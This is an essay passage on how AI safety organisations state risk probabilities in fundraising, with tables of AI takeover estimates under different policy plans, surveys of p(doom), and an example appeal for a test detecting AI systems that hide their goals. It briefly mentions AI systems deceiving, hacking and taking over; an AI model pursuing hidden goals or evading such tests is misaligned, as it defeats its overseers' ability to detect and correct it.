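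A portfolio can also make a group hard to criticise, because if it has told donors to expect nine in ten projects to fail, that many failures will look like part of the plan. The group can avoid this by saying beforehand what would count as a success and when it would drop each project. MIRI's planned experiments would mean more to a donor because MIRI also wanted to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments worked.

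A single group may not need a portfolio, since a large funder such as the UK's Alignment Project can fund a range of projects across the whole field. Such a funder may want Greyfield to offer one well-run long shot that differs from the others it has backed. A small donor with one gift to make can also back a single long shot, since other donors already fund a variety of projects.

### The risk under different levels of effort

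A writer can put numbers on both claims by giving the risk with and without the effort. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, estimated a 45% chance of an AI takeover under "Plan D", according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. He put the chance at 7% under "Plan A", a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown.

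In 2026 he raised the Plan A figure to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. By then he had helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how Plan A might unfold, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. Eli Lifland, a co-author, made separate estimates for a wider set of plans. Lifland's estimates appear below, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), with the range of odds that five *AI 2040* co-authors gave for each plan happening.

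| Plan | Risk of AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI work and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: US regulation buys time | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

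This format is useful because it expresses the danger and the remedy in the same unit, so the difference between two rows shows how much the extra effort would reduce the risk. A reader can see that the situation is bad without concluding that it is hopeless. The table also shows the value of modest steps. By Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C would cut the risk by 15 points, and the authors consider Plan C at least as likely as Plan A.

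CeSIA's head uses Greenblatt's numbers to argue that the field should spend more on persuading policymakers. He warns readers to discount the argument because he runs an organisation that does this work, and says that the direction matters more than the exact figures. Under the 2025 estimates, Plan A would remove 84% of the risk, or 38 percentage points, compared with 58%, or 26 points, under the 2026 estimates. He gives both pairs of figures, the newer one in a footnote. A fundraiser who quoted only the older pair would overstate the reduction in risk by nearly half.

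Even the newer figures describe what the world would gain from Plan A, which no single group can deliver. Suppose a $10 million campaign could raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point and lower the chance of Plan D by the same amount. It would lower the risk by 0.26 points, and a $10,000 gift would account for a reduction of about 1 in 385,000. This is close to Greyfield's original figure, but only because of the untested assumption that $10 million buys one point. Greenblatt himself, in a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says Plan A "isn't likely to happen", although he thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile.

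Two groups could also claim the same 26 points. A slowdown would reduce the risk partly because it would give researchers time to make AI systems safe, so Plan A needs both the treaty and the research. If a treaty campaign and a research laboratory each tell donors that their work would by itself lower the risk from 45% to 19%, the donors will count the benefit twice.

The plan may not account for the whole difference, either. Governments that managed to agree on Plan A would probably be more competent and more worried than today's, and might have handled AI better even without it. A conditional estimate of the risk, given that the world adopts Plan A, includes that advantage, but a donor wants to know how much the risk would fall if somebody got our own world to adopt the plan.

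Informed people disagree about every row. Greenblatt and Lifland worked on the same scenario, yet one puts the risk under Plan D at 45% and the other at 75%. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the scenario, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who study alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt development entirely. A fundraiser who quotes such numbers should therefore say who made each estimate and when, and mention at least one estimate that differs.

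In this format, Greyfield would have to print a gap of a tenth of a point, while people campaigning for treaties can cite a gap of 26 or 47 points. This difference may be why the format appeals more to those campaigners than to laboratories.

### The best use of money

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which pays for advertisements and a chatbot that explain the danger to the public, makes a stronger claim for its work than any of these groups. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* calls the fund's work "literally the most effective way to spend money right now".

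A claim like this at least answers the donor's question of which group to fund. Someone with $10,000 to give can't choose between groups just by learning that all of them are good. If the fund's staff believe theirs is the best, it isn't dishonest to say so. None of them draws a salary, even those who work full-time, which suggests they mean it.

But the evidence doesn't support the claim. The fund reports that about 5% of people who see its long Reddit advertisements click on them, against a usual 0.2% to 0.6%, and that each click costs 10 to 50 cents. So $10,000 would buy between 20,000 and 100,000 clicks. On a scale from 0 to 10, users of the chatbot rated how far it had changed their minds at nearly 5 on average. But these users chose to talk to a chatbot about extinction and to answer a question about it. Nobody checked what they believed a month later, and the fund describes no control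 group.

Even if every click permanently changed someone's mind, that would be far from showing that no other use of money is better. The fund would have to estimate what the newly persuaded people go on to do, how much this raises the chance of a treaty or law, and how much that treaty or law would reduce the danger. It would then have to make the same estimates for the alternatives, including MIRI, which it advises on communications. The page includes none of these estimates. If several groups each claimed to be the most effective use of money, at most one could be right.

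A narrower comparison is easier to defend than "most effective", which nobody can usefully dispute until the fund says what it compared itself with. Soares argued in 2015 that a donation to MIRI would go much further then than several years later, because the field was just taking shape and early work could influence its direction. He was also making a claim about the best use of money, but he named the alternative, waiting, and gave a reason that donors could dispute.

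### Rewriting a vague appeal

Imagine that Greyfield drafts this message for the end of 2026:

> AI could transform our world or end it, and time to make it safe is running out. Greyfield's researchers are working on this and are closer than ever to a breakthrough. A gift of any size today would help secure humanity's future.

Nothing in it is exactly false, but a reader can't tell what would have to happen for AI to end the world, when it might happen, what the breakthrough is or what a dollar would do. Here is a version that answers those questions:

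> If AI companies build systems smarter than any person within the next ten years, we think there is about a 70% chance that people will lose control of them, with catastrophic results. Some researchers put the risk far lower, and some higher. We are developing a test to detect when an AI system is hiding its real goals. By December 2029, we want it to catch nine out of ten hidden goals that an outside team has planted in AI systems, and to raise a false alarm about no more than one honest system in twenty. With $2 million, we think we have a 50% chance of succeeding. The test would not make AI safe by itself, because companies might ignore it and a system that passed could still go wrong. Our best guess is that a working test would lower the chance of catastrophe by a little less than a tenth of a percentage point. For a danger this large, we think that is worth paying for. We have raised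 $1.5 million. If we raise no more, we can try the test on only one company's systems, and our chance of success falls to 40%. The next $500,000 would pay for trials on systems from two other companies. If the test can't catch half of the planted goals by the end of 2027, we will publish what we learned and stop.

The first sentence states the condition, so readers can adjust the figure. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that companies will build such systems within ten years can halve the risk to 35% for that period, and halve the value of the gift too. The appeal gives time spans for both the danger (ten years) and the project (three years). An outside team could judge whether the project has met its goal, and the promise to stop gives donors something to check long before 2029.

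The last paragraph contains the marginal claim that an extra $500,000 raises the programme's odds of success by ten percentage points. A working test would lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points, after the director allows for the test being most likely to work where alignment is easiest. If the extra chance of success is spread over easy and hard cases in the same way, the $500,000 lowers the risk by about 1 in 14,000, and a $10,000 gift lowers it by about 1 in 700,000. This is less than the whole-budget average of 1 in 550,000 per $10,000, because a donor who gives now is funding the last $500,000, which in this example does less per dollar than the first $1.5 million.

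The new version is nearly six times as long and a good deal less exciting, and it might raise less money. The experiments on health messages suggest that the admission of doubt is not the main risk. The length and the technical detail are more worrying in a letter to small donors, so Greyfield could send them a shorter version:

> If companies build AI smarter than any person in the next ten years, we think people will probably lose control of it. We have an even chance of building a test by 2029 that catches AI systems hiding their goals, which would slightly reduce the danger. Another $500,000 would let us try the test on three companies' systems instead of one.

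## Judging an appeal as a donor or grantmaker

Greyfield's short letter is honest, but a donor who reads it still can't tell whether $10,000 would do more good there than somewhere else. Five questions cover most of what is missing, and they work best in this order:

1. Which of the three probabilities does the group give: the odds of survival, the programme's odds of success, or the marginal impact of a gift?
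2. What is the group comparing itself with?
3. Which of its past forecasts came true?
4. What would happen without the gift?
5. What result would make the group stop?

In its short letter, Greyfield states two of the probabilities in words. It writes that people will "probably" lose control of AI and that the test has "an even chance" of working. It adds that a working test would only "slightly" reduce the danger, so the donor should ask by how much, a figure Greyfield gave in its longer letter. Another group might answer with the whole field's chances, or with its own chances of finishing a paper. The donor can then ask how much of the danger would go away if the group succeeded.

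The letter compares a larger Greyfield, running trials on three companies' systems, with a smaller one running trials on one. A donor also needs a comparison with other groups. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, made a comparison of this kind in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. He wrote that some gifts to politicians and political action committees seem "5x as impactful" as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, US nonprofits that may lobby without limit. He gave no calculation, but he named the alternative, so a donor can ask him about it.

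Nobody can score a forecast of human survival in time to use the result, but a group can forecast its own milestones, which donors can check sooner. A single miss means little, since a group that gives even odds should miss half the time. Ten forecasts are more useful. Suppose a group gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance and reaches eight of them. If each milestone really had only a 50% chance, the group would reach eight or more about 5% of the time. If a group has no such record, the donor can check whether it hired the people and finished the work described in its last appeal.

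The answer to the fourth question can greatly change the value of a gift. By Greyfield's figures, $10,000 towards its last $500,000 lowers the risk by about 1 in 700,000. But a large funder might fill the gap if small donors didn't, and the gift would then free $10,000 of that funder's money for its next choice. If the chance of this is 60%, and $10,000 for the next choice lowers the risk only by the field's rough average of 1 in 3.7 million, the gift lowers the risk by about 1 in 1.4 million in expectation.

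The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants ask for part of their money as a pledge to match other people's gifts, so a match partly reflects how a group chose to raise money. Donors sometimes take a matching offer as a sign of approval, but it doesn't show that the fund prefers that group to the others it supports.

Greyfield has promised to stop if its test can't catch half of the planted goals by the end of 2027. The donor should check that the outside team, not Greyfield, will decide whether the test has passed. A promise to stop is more believable from a group that has already closed a failing project.

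### A donor's questions to MIRI

MIRI faced several of these questions under its 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked for a list of its outputs and its budget over several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept much of its research private in case it helped people build dangerous AI. They thought this might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. Even for a project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the cost and hours of work, and say whether the project was still going.

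A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the lists were missing mainly because MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one at length. Secrecy mattered less. The employee said MIRI was asking only donors who would pay for experiments that mostly fail and occasionally succeed spectacularly, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

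The reader wasn't satisfied, and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew that those projects' goals had been worth pursuing, and which failures had been good bets at the time. The reader pointed out that other organisations also change direction often and still have to answer such questions for their funders.

The employee then named two successes, MIRI's theoretical research on AI agents and the 2025 book, and one failure, an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and produced essentially nothing. The employee still thought the push had been the right bet. Smaller and clearer projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones. The employee also believed that MIRI's internal odds were fairly accurate, but could not offer a comparison that would help an outsider judge its future projects.

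The employee was right that a group can't defend every long shot in detail. If MIRI tries twenty things that each have a 5% chance of working, writing a full case for each would take up much of the time it needs to try them, and cautious donors might veto the best ones. It is also unusual, and decent, for a fundraiser to tell people that they may be the wrong donors.

But a group can account for its past work even if it doesn't know what it will do next, and the reader had the better argument on this point. The two successes don't settle the matter, because researchers can find an idea influential without it making AI any safer, and MIRI itself had concluded by the end of 2024 that alignment research had gone too slowly to prevent disaster. The remark about accurate odds could have been the most useful in the exchange if MIRI had published the forecasts behind it. Thirty past forecasts and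 their results, even without project names, would let a donor judge the long shots as a group.

Critics in the same discussion also pointed to Yudkowsky's record of scepticism about neural networks, the technology behind all of today's leading AI systems. He had held that view for years, and they thought it should lower people's confidence in MIRI. The employee answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves.

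The comparison helps only someone who already accepts that advanced AI will work against us, which is the disputed point. Still, a wrong guess about technology is weak evidence against a claim that doesn't depend on that guess. The employee also said that current systems deceive and hack as MIRI had predicted. A donor could check this if MIRI listed its predictions and when it made them.

### What institutional funders ask about the odds

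Large funders tend to estimate a project's chances themselves instead of asking the applicant for a number. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists its main criteria, none of which requires a probability of success: a plausible way for the project to reduce catastrophic risk, a good track record, sound strategic judgment, awareness of what could go wrong, and a reasonable cost. Applicants had to identify the most important risks rather than list every possible one.

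Another of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* pages, on AI for forecasting, is more explicit about odds. Its two main criteria were how likely a project was to succeed and how much it would improve important decisions if it did. Staff judged the likelihood from the budget, the team's experience and whether similar projects had worked. This is close to the multiplication a donor would do with Greyfield's figures, except that the funder estimates the odds itself. Coefficient Giving is closing the fund that ran this call but said it would finish evaluating the proposals.

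A low chance of success doesn't rule a project out. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the funder said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail". It initially expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but found that good ones could fall anywhere in between, according to an article about its grantmaking in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

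Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too hopeful than too gloomy, which is a reason to prefer the safer of two projects that look equally good. Its staff also don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like, so an applicant with a clear goal and a 10% chance of reaching it is in a better position than one who sounds confident about a vague goal.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research acknowledged that none of the current approaches may be enough to align superintelligence, and invited new "moonshots" for that reason. But it set a high bar for them, and advised applicants with more than one idea to submit one on a different topic. The first application was only 300 words long, which left little room to defend an unfamiliar idea.

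The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different method, described in its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. Between four and twelve "recommenders" read the applications and work out the amounts with the funders, using software that simulates the grants. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) explains that recommenders state how much they value additional money for each group, which means they judge marginal impact directly. In its 2026 guidance, the fund does not ask applicants for a probability of success. The recommenders change with every round and may disagree with their predecessors. The fund also changes the process often and tells applicants that a later round may suit them better (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so a rejected group may have good reason to apply again.

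The Long-Term Future Fund, the small-grants fund that preceded the Transformative AI Fund, also relied on its grantmakers' personal views about whether a grant was a good enough use of limited money for improving the long-term future. A notice to donors on the grants website Granted AI, apparently from this fund, is unusually frank about tractability. It says there is "no robust way of knowing" whether progress on things like research questions will improve the long-term future, and it directs people who want strong feedback to a global health fund instead.

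The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on delivery. AISI's *How to apply* says that the Alignment Project judges whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver it. AISI doesn't ask for numerical odds of success or set a minimum. The work must be feasible within the proposed time and budget but go beyond small improvements, so applicants, like fundraisers, have to balance ambition against realism. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

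The institute usually pays monthly for work already done, once the team has reported on its milestones, and it requires a final evaluation. A private donor can rarely insist on such terms but can split a gift in two and send the second half after seeing what the first half paid for.

Funders' own forecasts are also worth checking. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 forecasts that Open Philanthropy staff had made about grants in all its causes, such as whether a grantee would reach a milestone. Staff were reasonably accurate overall. The main exception was the eight forecasts of 90% or more, of which only slightly more than half (about five) came true. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, a result that poor would occur less than 1% of the time.

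At the other end, forecasts below 10% averaged 6%, and 12% of them came true. So staff were too confident about near-certain successes and somewhat underestimated long shots. Prieto warns that the same people usually made and scored the forecasts, and that they spent only seconds or minutes on most of them. One reader suggested that staff might have raised some forecasts to make a grant look better, which would be shading inside the funder, but the data can't show whether anyone did.

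### Donors who don't need optimism

A group doesn't always have to convince donors that its plan will work. One donor, who published a long account of their choices in November 2025, saw no feasible plan. They didn't expect the campaign for a pause in AI development to succeed, and had no more faith in moderate regulation or alignment research. They still put p(doom) at only around 50%, because they thought many kinds of luck could save us, each unlikely but together giving decent odds. For example, existing methods might turn out to be good enough, or superintelligence might be decades away.

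The donor decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress, because a pause seemed the least bad option. They compared plans with one another and didn't need any of them to have a good chance of success. On the logistic curve, survival odds of 50% are a good reason to give, but a weaker one if survival depends mainly on luck.

This donor still had to make a modest claim about tractability. They looked for research on whether protests work and found fairly good evidence that peaceful nationwide protests do, but no good evidence that small ones like PauseAI US's do. They also admitted having no strong argument for ranking a pause above the other plans. They based the gift on a comparison of plans that another pessimist could easily make differently.

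*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion without such gloom. It argues that research groups already receive tens of millions of dollars each, while political work is underfunded. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Many foundations can't easily fund political groups and others worry about their reputation, so individual donors are in the best position to fund this work.

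Gifts to 501(c)(4)s aren't tax-deductible. In the essay's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a political group, where each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the research gift.

The essay's best argument is that AI companies can ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it. That is a problem for Greyfield, whose director expects a working test to achieve little, partly because companies might not adopt it. But a law requiring companies to test for hidden goals won't help much unless somebody has built a test. The argument therefore supports moving the next gift to politics, which is a weaker conclusion than the title's.

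The figures are also less reliable than they look. By searching for the word "policy", the author counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025. A commenter named five more, and the author conceded that the method wasn't robust, though all five seemed to have gone to charities with limited freedom to lobby. The $310,000 is one group's spending on lobbying, and another group that the essay recommends, Public First Action, had received $20 million from Anthropic.

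Even an accurate count would show only that political work is neglected. With $100 million on the other side, an extra $10,000 might be unusually valuable or might change nothing. The donor who chose PauseAI US responded to the essay by arguing that the split between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, since charities that campaign are also short of money. The donor also noted that lobbying happens out of sight, so it is hard to tell who is good at it. A donor who moves from research to politics may find a more neglected cause but have more trouble answering the third and fourth questions.

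### Discounting a very high claim

If a group says that a dollar given to it does 100 times as much good as one given to a typical charity, it has probably overestimated, because few charities are that good and estimates of impact are often badly wrong. A donor can correct for this by moving the estimate towards their prior, which is what they already believed about how much charities differ. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

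The calculation is simplest in powers of ten, where 100-fold is two. Let s be the spread of the prior and e the typical error in the group's estimate, both measured as standard deviations in powers of ten. If both follow a bell curve, the donor should keep this share of the claimed powers:

share kept = s²/(s² + e²)

If the error is as large as the spread, the donor keeps half of the two powers of ten, and the 100-fold advantage becomes 10-fold. If the error is twice the spread, the donor keeps a fifth, or 0.4 powers, and the advantage becomes about 2.5-fold. Modest claims shrink too. Stein-Perlman's factor of 5 falls to 2.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Greyfield's 1 in 700,000, which is about five times the field's rough average, becomes roughly 1 in 2.7 million after the larger discount.

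Donors can discount a claim much less if they get several independent estimates that agree with it. *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* discusses how independent evidence can overcome the suspicion that a figure is too good to be true. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the average of four estimates has half the error of one. The table shows how much of the 100-fold claim remains after the discount if every estimate agrees on it.

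| Number of independent estimates | Each error equals the prior's spread | Each error is twice the prior's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 4 | 40-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 | 70-fold | 32-fold |

Agreement is much weaker evidence if the estimators share a mistake. People who estimate the value of alignment work often read the same essays and start from the same few forecasts. If their shared error is as large as the prior's spread, even a thousand of them can't raise the figure above 10-fold. What they estimated also matters. Ten experts who agree that Greyfield's test will work haven't given the donor any evidence that AI companies will use it.

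Sometimes an estimate is wrong from the start rather than merely too high, and *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* gives an example. A donor considers funding an invention that has a 50% chance of a return of 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a return of 100, and otherwise no return. The average return is 0.51. An analyst then reports a return of 100, but has only a 50% chance of working out the answer correctly and otherwise picks one of the three returns at random. The report makes the high return four times as likely relative to the others, yet the average rises only to 0.54. If five independent analysts all reported 100, the average would be about 9.7.

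The essay's main objection is that a donor can choose a prior so narrow that no charity could overcome it. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, an estimate lies ten standard deviations above the average of a bell curve. Such a prior makes a value that high about 10^22 times less likely than an average one before anyone has looked at the evidence. A donor who has decided beforehand that no charity can be 100 times better than usual is rejecting the claim outright rather than discounting it.

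Shrinkage in powers of ten also gives the median of the donor's range, while expected value depends on the average, which a few enormous successes can pull up. If the prior's spread is one power of ten, the group's average impact after shrinkage is about 38 times a typical charity's in the 10-fold case and 21 times in the 2.5-fold case. But on the same prior, a charity picked at random would average 14 times the typical one, for the same reason. The group's expected impact is therefore only about 2.7 times that of a random pick in the first case and 1.5 times in the second.

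A donor can also discount too much. Greyfield's director may already have lowered the estimate because most research projects disappoint, and a donor who lowers it again for that reason counts the same doubt twice. Greyfield can prevent this by giving the estimate before and after its own discount and explaining the difference.

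## Testing whether stated odds are pulled toward the middle

A donor who adjusts every very high claim downward assumes that groups overstate what they can do. If groups instead pulled their stated odds toward the middle, the donor would have to raise some figures and lower others. A group that puts the danger at 60% might privately think it is 90%, while one that says 20% might think it is 2%.

### Four reasons why odds might cluster

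Middling odds can have at least four causes, and only the last involves misreporting. People may sincerely average over easy and hard versions of the problem. The field may also lose people with more extreme views, because those who see no danger may never join and those who see no hope may leave. Funders may choose groups with middling views, which is sensible if extra effort achieves most near even odds. Finally, groups may shift the odds they publish toward the middle.

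| Cause | Public compared with anonymous estimates | Appeals compared with the same authors' other writing | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | No gap | No gap | Estimates move when the evidence does |
| People joining and leaving | No gap | No gap | Outsiders and former staff hold more extreme views |
| Funders' choices | No gap | No gap | Rejected groups state more extreme odds than funded ones |
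| Shading | Public estimates nearer the middle | Appeals nearer the middle | The gap shrinks when a group doesn't need money |

Only shading predicts a gap between public and anonymous odds, but finding no gap wouldn't quite rule it out, because anyone who adjusts a number without noticing will give the same number anonymously. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had done this when he saw two 80% figures on a slide in support of MIRI.

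Public estimates would also have to be closer to the middle than private ones, not just different from them. If everyone understates the danger in public to sound reasonable, pessimists move toward the middle but optimists move further from it.

### How widely the estimates vary

The most recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February the organisers asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

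The estimates cluster loosely at best. Someone who says 50% gives odds of catastrophe six times as high as someone who says 14%. But nobody said 1% or 99%. On the logistic success curve, even the person at 14% would expect a small push to achieve about half as much as it would at 50%. Most of these people therefore have a reason to think their work matters, which both sincere belief and selection would predict.

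The question covered catastrophes from any cause, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what counted as permanently losing power. One respondent excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans like those alive today no longer existed. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given quite different numbers.

The guest list drew more criticism than the wording. One critic thought the organisers had invited people from like-minded organisations that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another listed five groups with distinct outlooks: those around MIRI, those around PauseAI, those around Anthropic, academic machine-learning researchers, and people who study the social side of AI risk. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The organisers accepted that an event about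 existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the survey had still captured a wide range of opinion.

Who was missing matters for the hypothesis because leaving out people from MIRI and PauseAI would remove high estimates, and leaving out academics would probably remove low ones. Leaving out both groups would produce middling answers even if nobody had moved their stated odds toward the middle.

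Estimates are much lower outside the field. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers answered questions about human extinction in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the medians were 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question, so the result doesn't come only from a worried minority. Some participants disliked the questions, including one quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* who regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

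Forecasters gave even lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about various risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%.

Unsurprisingly, people who work on a danger rate it higher than people who don't, because someone who thinks the risk is 0.38% has little reason to take a job at Greyfield. Selection can also affect the comparison group. A forecaster who becomes alarmed about AI may leave forecasting to work on it, which would lower the average estimate among the remaining forecasters.

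Learning about the subject may raise people's estimates too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and the survey can't show whether familiarity causes worry or worry leads people to become familiar with the ideas.

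Field describes two outlooks, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they can't, so a middling average might hide two opposed camps. But the evidence for the camps is correlations between beliefs, and beliefs can be correlated even if most people hold moderate versions of them.

There is less evidence that the field loses people who see no hope. One applicant to a prominent effective altruist organisation later learned that someone there had recorded them as "a bit of a downer". Coworkers elsewhere found them unusually cheerful, and the applicant concluded that the community hires people who believe problems are solvable. This is one person's account of one rejection, and the applicant's manager had also complained about slow technical progress. The account suggests how selection could favour hope about the remedy, but it offers little evidence about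 views of the danger.

There is even less evidence about how funders choose. Coefficient Giving and AISI publish criteria about an applicant's plan and team rather than their p(doom), so it is less likely that they select directly on that number. Staff could still favor applicants whose outlook is similar to their own. Testing this would require risk estimates from the groups that funders turned down.

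### Public and anonymous estimates

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer from the 44 people who replied was 40%, and the median was 30%.

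The five who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while people who named another employer averaged 28%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance to a similar claim about unsolved safety problems, but only 11 of 19 did.

A parallel survey produced much lower figures. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. The question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey.

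Part of the difference came from who replied. MIRI staff made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 2% in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people type any number, whereas Clarke and colleagues offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high.

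| People asked | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | 5% or 10% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Much worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% |
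| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Bensinger suspected that people understate the danger in public. He argued that a person sounds like a careful scientist when calling a risk unlikely but worth attention, and like a crank when calling it likely. People might also fear starting a panic, or not want to spend time defending an unusual view.

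One person who discussed the results noticed only afterwards that, in two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, they had given unusually low odds that AI would transform the world within ten years. This is direct evidence of shading, but it involves one person and concerns how soon AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be.

Michael Aird compared Bensinger's results with about 15 earlier estimates he had collected and found that they were roughly the fourth highest. This would make sense if anonymity let people speak freely, but Aird pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, produced notably lower figures. If people understate the risk only when others can see their names, those figures should have been high too.

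Aird considered whether those surveys had come out low by chance, but thought this sounded a little like an after-the-fact explanation. A defender of the theory replied that one of the three dated from 2008 and another had asked AI researchers in general, who reason differently from safety specialists. Aird's objection is still a good one, because three of the four anonymous surveys came out low, so anonymity can't be the main explanation. Some people may still shade their public estimates, since none of the comparisons matched the same people's public and anonymous statements.

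The summit's organisers could make that comparison if respondents let them match each survey answer to the same person's published estimate. Suppose all 59 respondents had published one, and the gap between the two figures typically varied by about 15 percentage points from person to person. The organisers could then reliably detect an average shift of five or six points. They would have to count both a pessimist's lower public figure and an optimist's higher one as shifts toward the middle, because otherwise the two would cancel out.

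Comparing appeals with their authors' other writing is harder, because most appeals, including those from Transluce, CLR and FAR.AI, contain no odds. A group that worries about how 90% would sound to donors can leave the number out instead of misstating it.

A group can also reach a middling figure by choosing among honest estimates. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described several situations and gave the risk of AI takeover in each, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. A fundraiser who quoted only his 45% for Plan D would be quoting him accurately, but might have picked that number for its effect.

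Sometimes the tone is misleading instead. Buck Shlegeris published his talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023) with a note regretting that his attitude in it now seemed "way too blasé". He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if AI companies followed the kind of plan he had described and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He may have become more worried after giving the talk, so this isn't a clear case of shading, but the audience could easily have left with a lower estimate than his.

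### Pressure to state a higher risk

Critics of AI safety often suspect that researchers overstate the risk rather than understate it. In an online discussion of why safety researchers give higher estimates than forecasters, one critic argued that the researchers' jobs and social standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Others replied that AI safety is a poor way to get rich, that AI developers have just as strong an incentive to play down the danger, and that safety researchers could easily find other work.

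The reply about developers shows that having an incentive doesn't by itself settle the question, since almost everyone in the debate has one. The other two replies are weaker than they look, because the field can now pay for many jobs and not everyone in advocacy or fundraising could move to a software company. Status also matters to people who don't need the money. Aird admitted that he had some reason to prefer high estimates, because they made his work seem more important.

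Still, the charge is incomplete, because a research group's income depends on donors believing that its work can help as well as that the danger is real. If income depended on the danger alone, estimates would drift toward 100%, and the summit's answers didn't. The need to persuade donors that the work can help could hold the estimates down, but so could honest disagreement with the pessimists.

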